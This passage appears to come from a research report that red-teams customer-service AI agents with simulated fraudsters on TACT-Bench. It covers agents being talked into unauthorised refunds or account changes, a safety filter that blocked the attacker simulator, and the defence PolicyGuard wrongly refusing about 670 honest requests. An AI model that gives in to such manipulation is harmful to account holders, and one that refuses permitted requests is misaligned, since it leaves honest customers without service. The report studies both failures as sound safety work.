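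GPT-5.6 Sol played the attackers in all the main tests. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for three of the agents lowered failure rates by 1 to 5 percentage points, so the results don't depend heavily on the choice of simulator. Both simulators followed the same written stories, though, and neither had anything to gain. A real attacker might open ten chats, stop at the first success, or leave without asking for the permitted alternative. The 17% breach rate is therefore more useful for estimating fraud losses than the 39% failure rate.

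The provider's safety filter also sometimes blocked the simulator from playing an attacker. The researchers discarded eight of the 918 base conversations for this reason, all of them with Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played those eight attackers, the agents failed every time, so the exclusions made the two agents look safer than they were by at most about two percentage points.

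### Firmness and false suspicion

Most customers aren't trying to cheat the shop, so even a small rise in wrongful refusals can affect more people than the attacks do. Suppose 10,000 customers make requests as sensitive as those in TACT-Bench, and 1% of them are adversarial. At the average rates, PolicyGuard would prevent about 11 breaches and cause about 670 more requests from honest customers to fail. PolicyGuard would be worthwhile only if a breach cost the shop about 60 times as much as a failed honest request, or about six times as much if 10% of customers were adversarial.

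An unauthorised $80 refund probably isn't 60 times as bad as a failed request that an employee can fix, but giving a stranger access to someone's account might be. The shop could therefore use the stricter check for changes to recovery emails and a lighter one for small refunds. Most ordinary requests resemble attacks less than these benign tasks do, so there would probably be fewer wrongful refusals in practice.

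Firmness is easier to justify when it applies to the action instead of the person. Comparing the card in a refund call with the card on the order stops Maya's former partner without inconveniencing anyone who is owed a refund to the original card. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the customer is lying, and it can refuse without accusing anyone. It should also judge each new request on its own merits, because a customer's earlier forbidden request or helpfulness doesn't determine whether the policy allows the next request.
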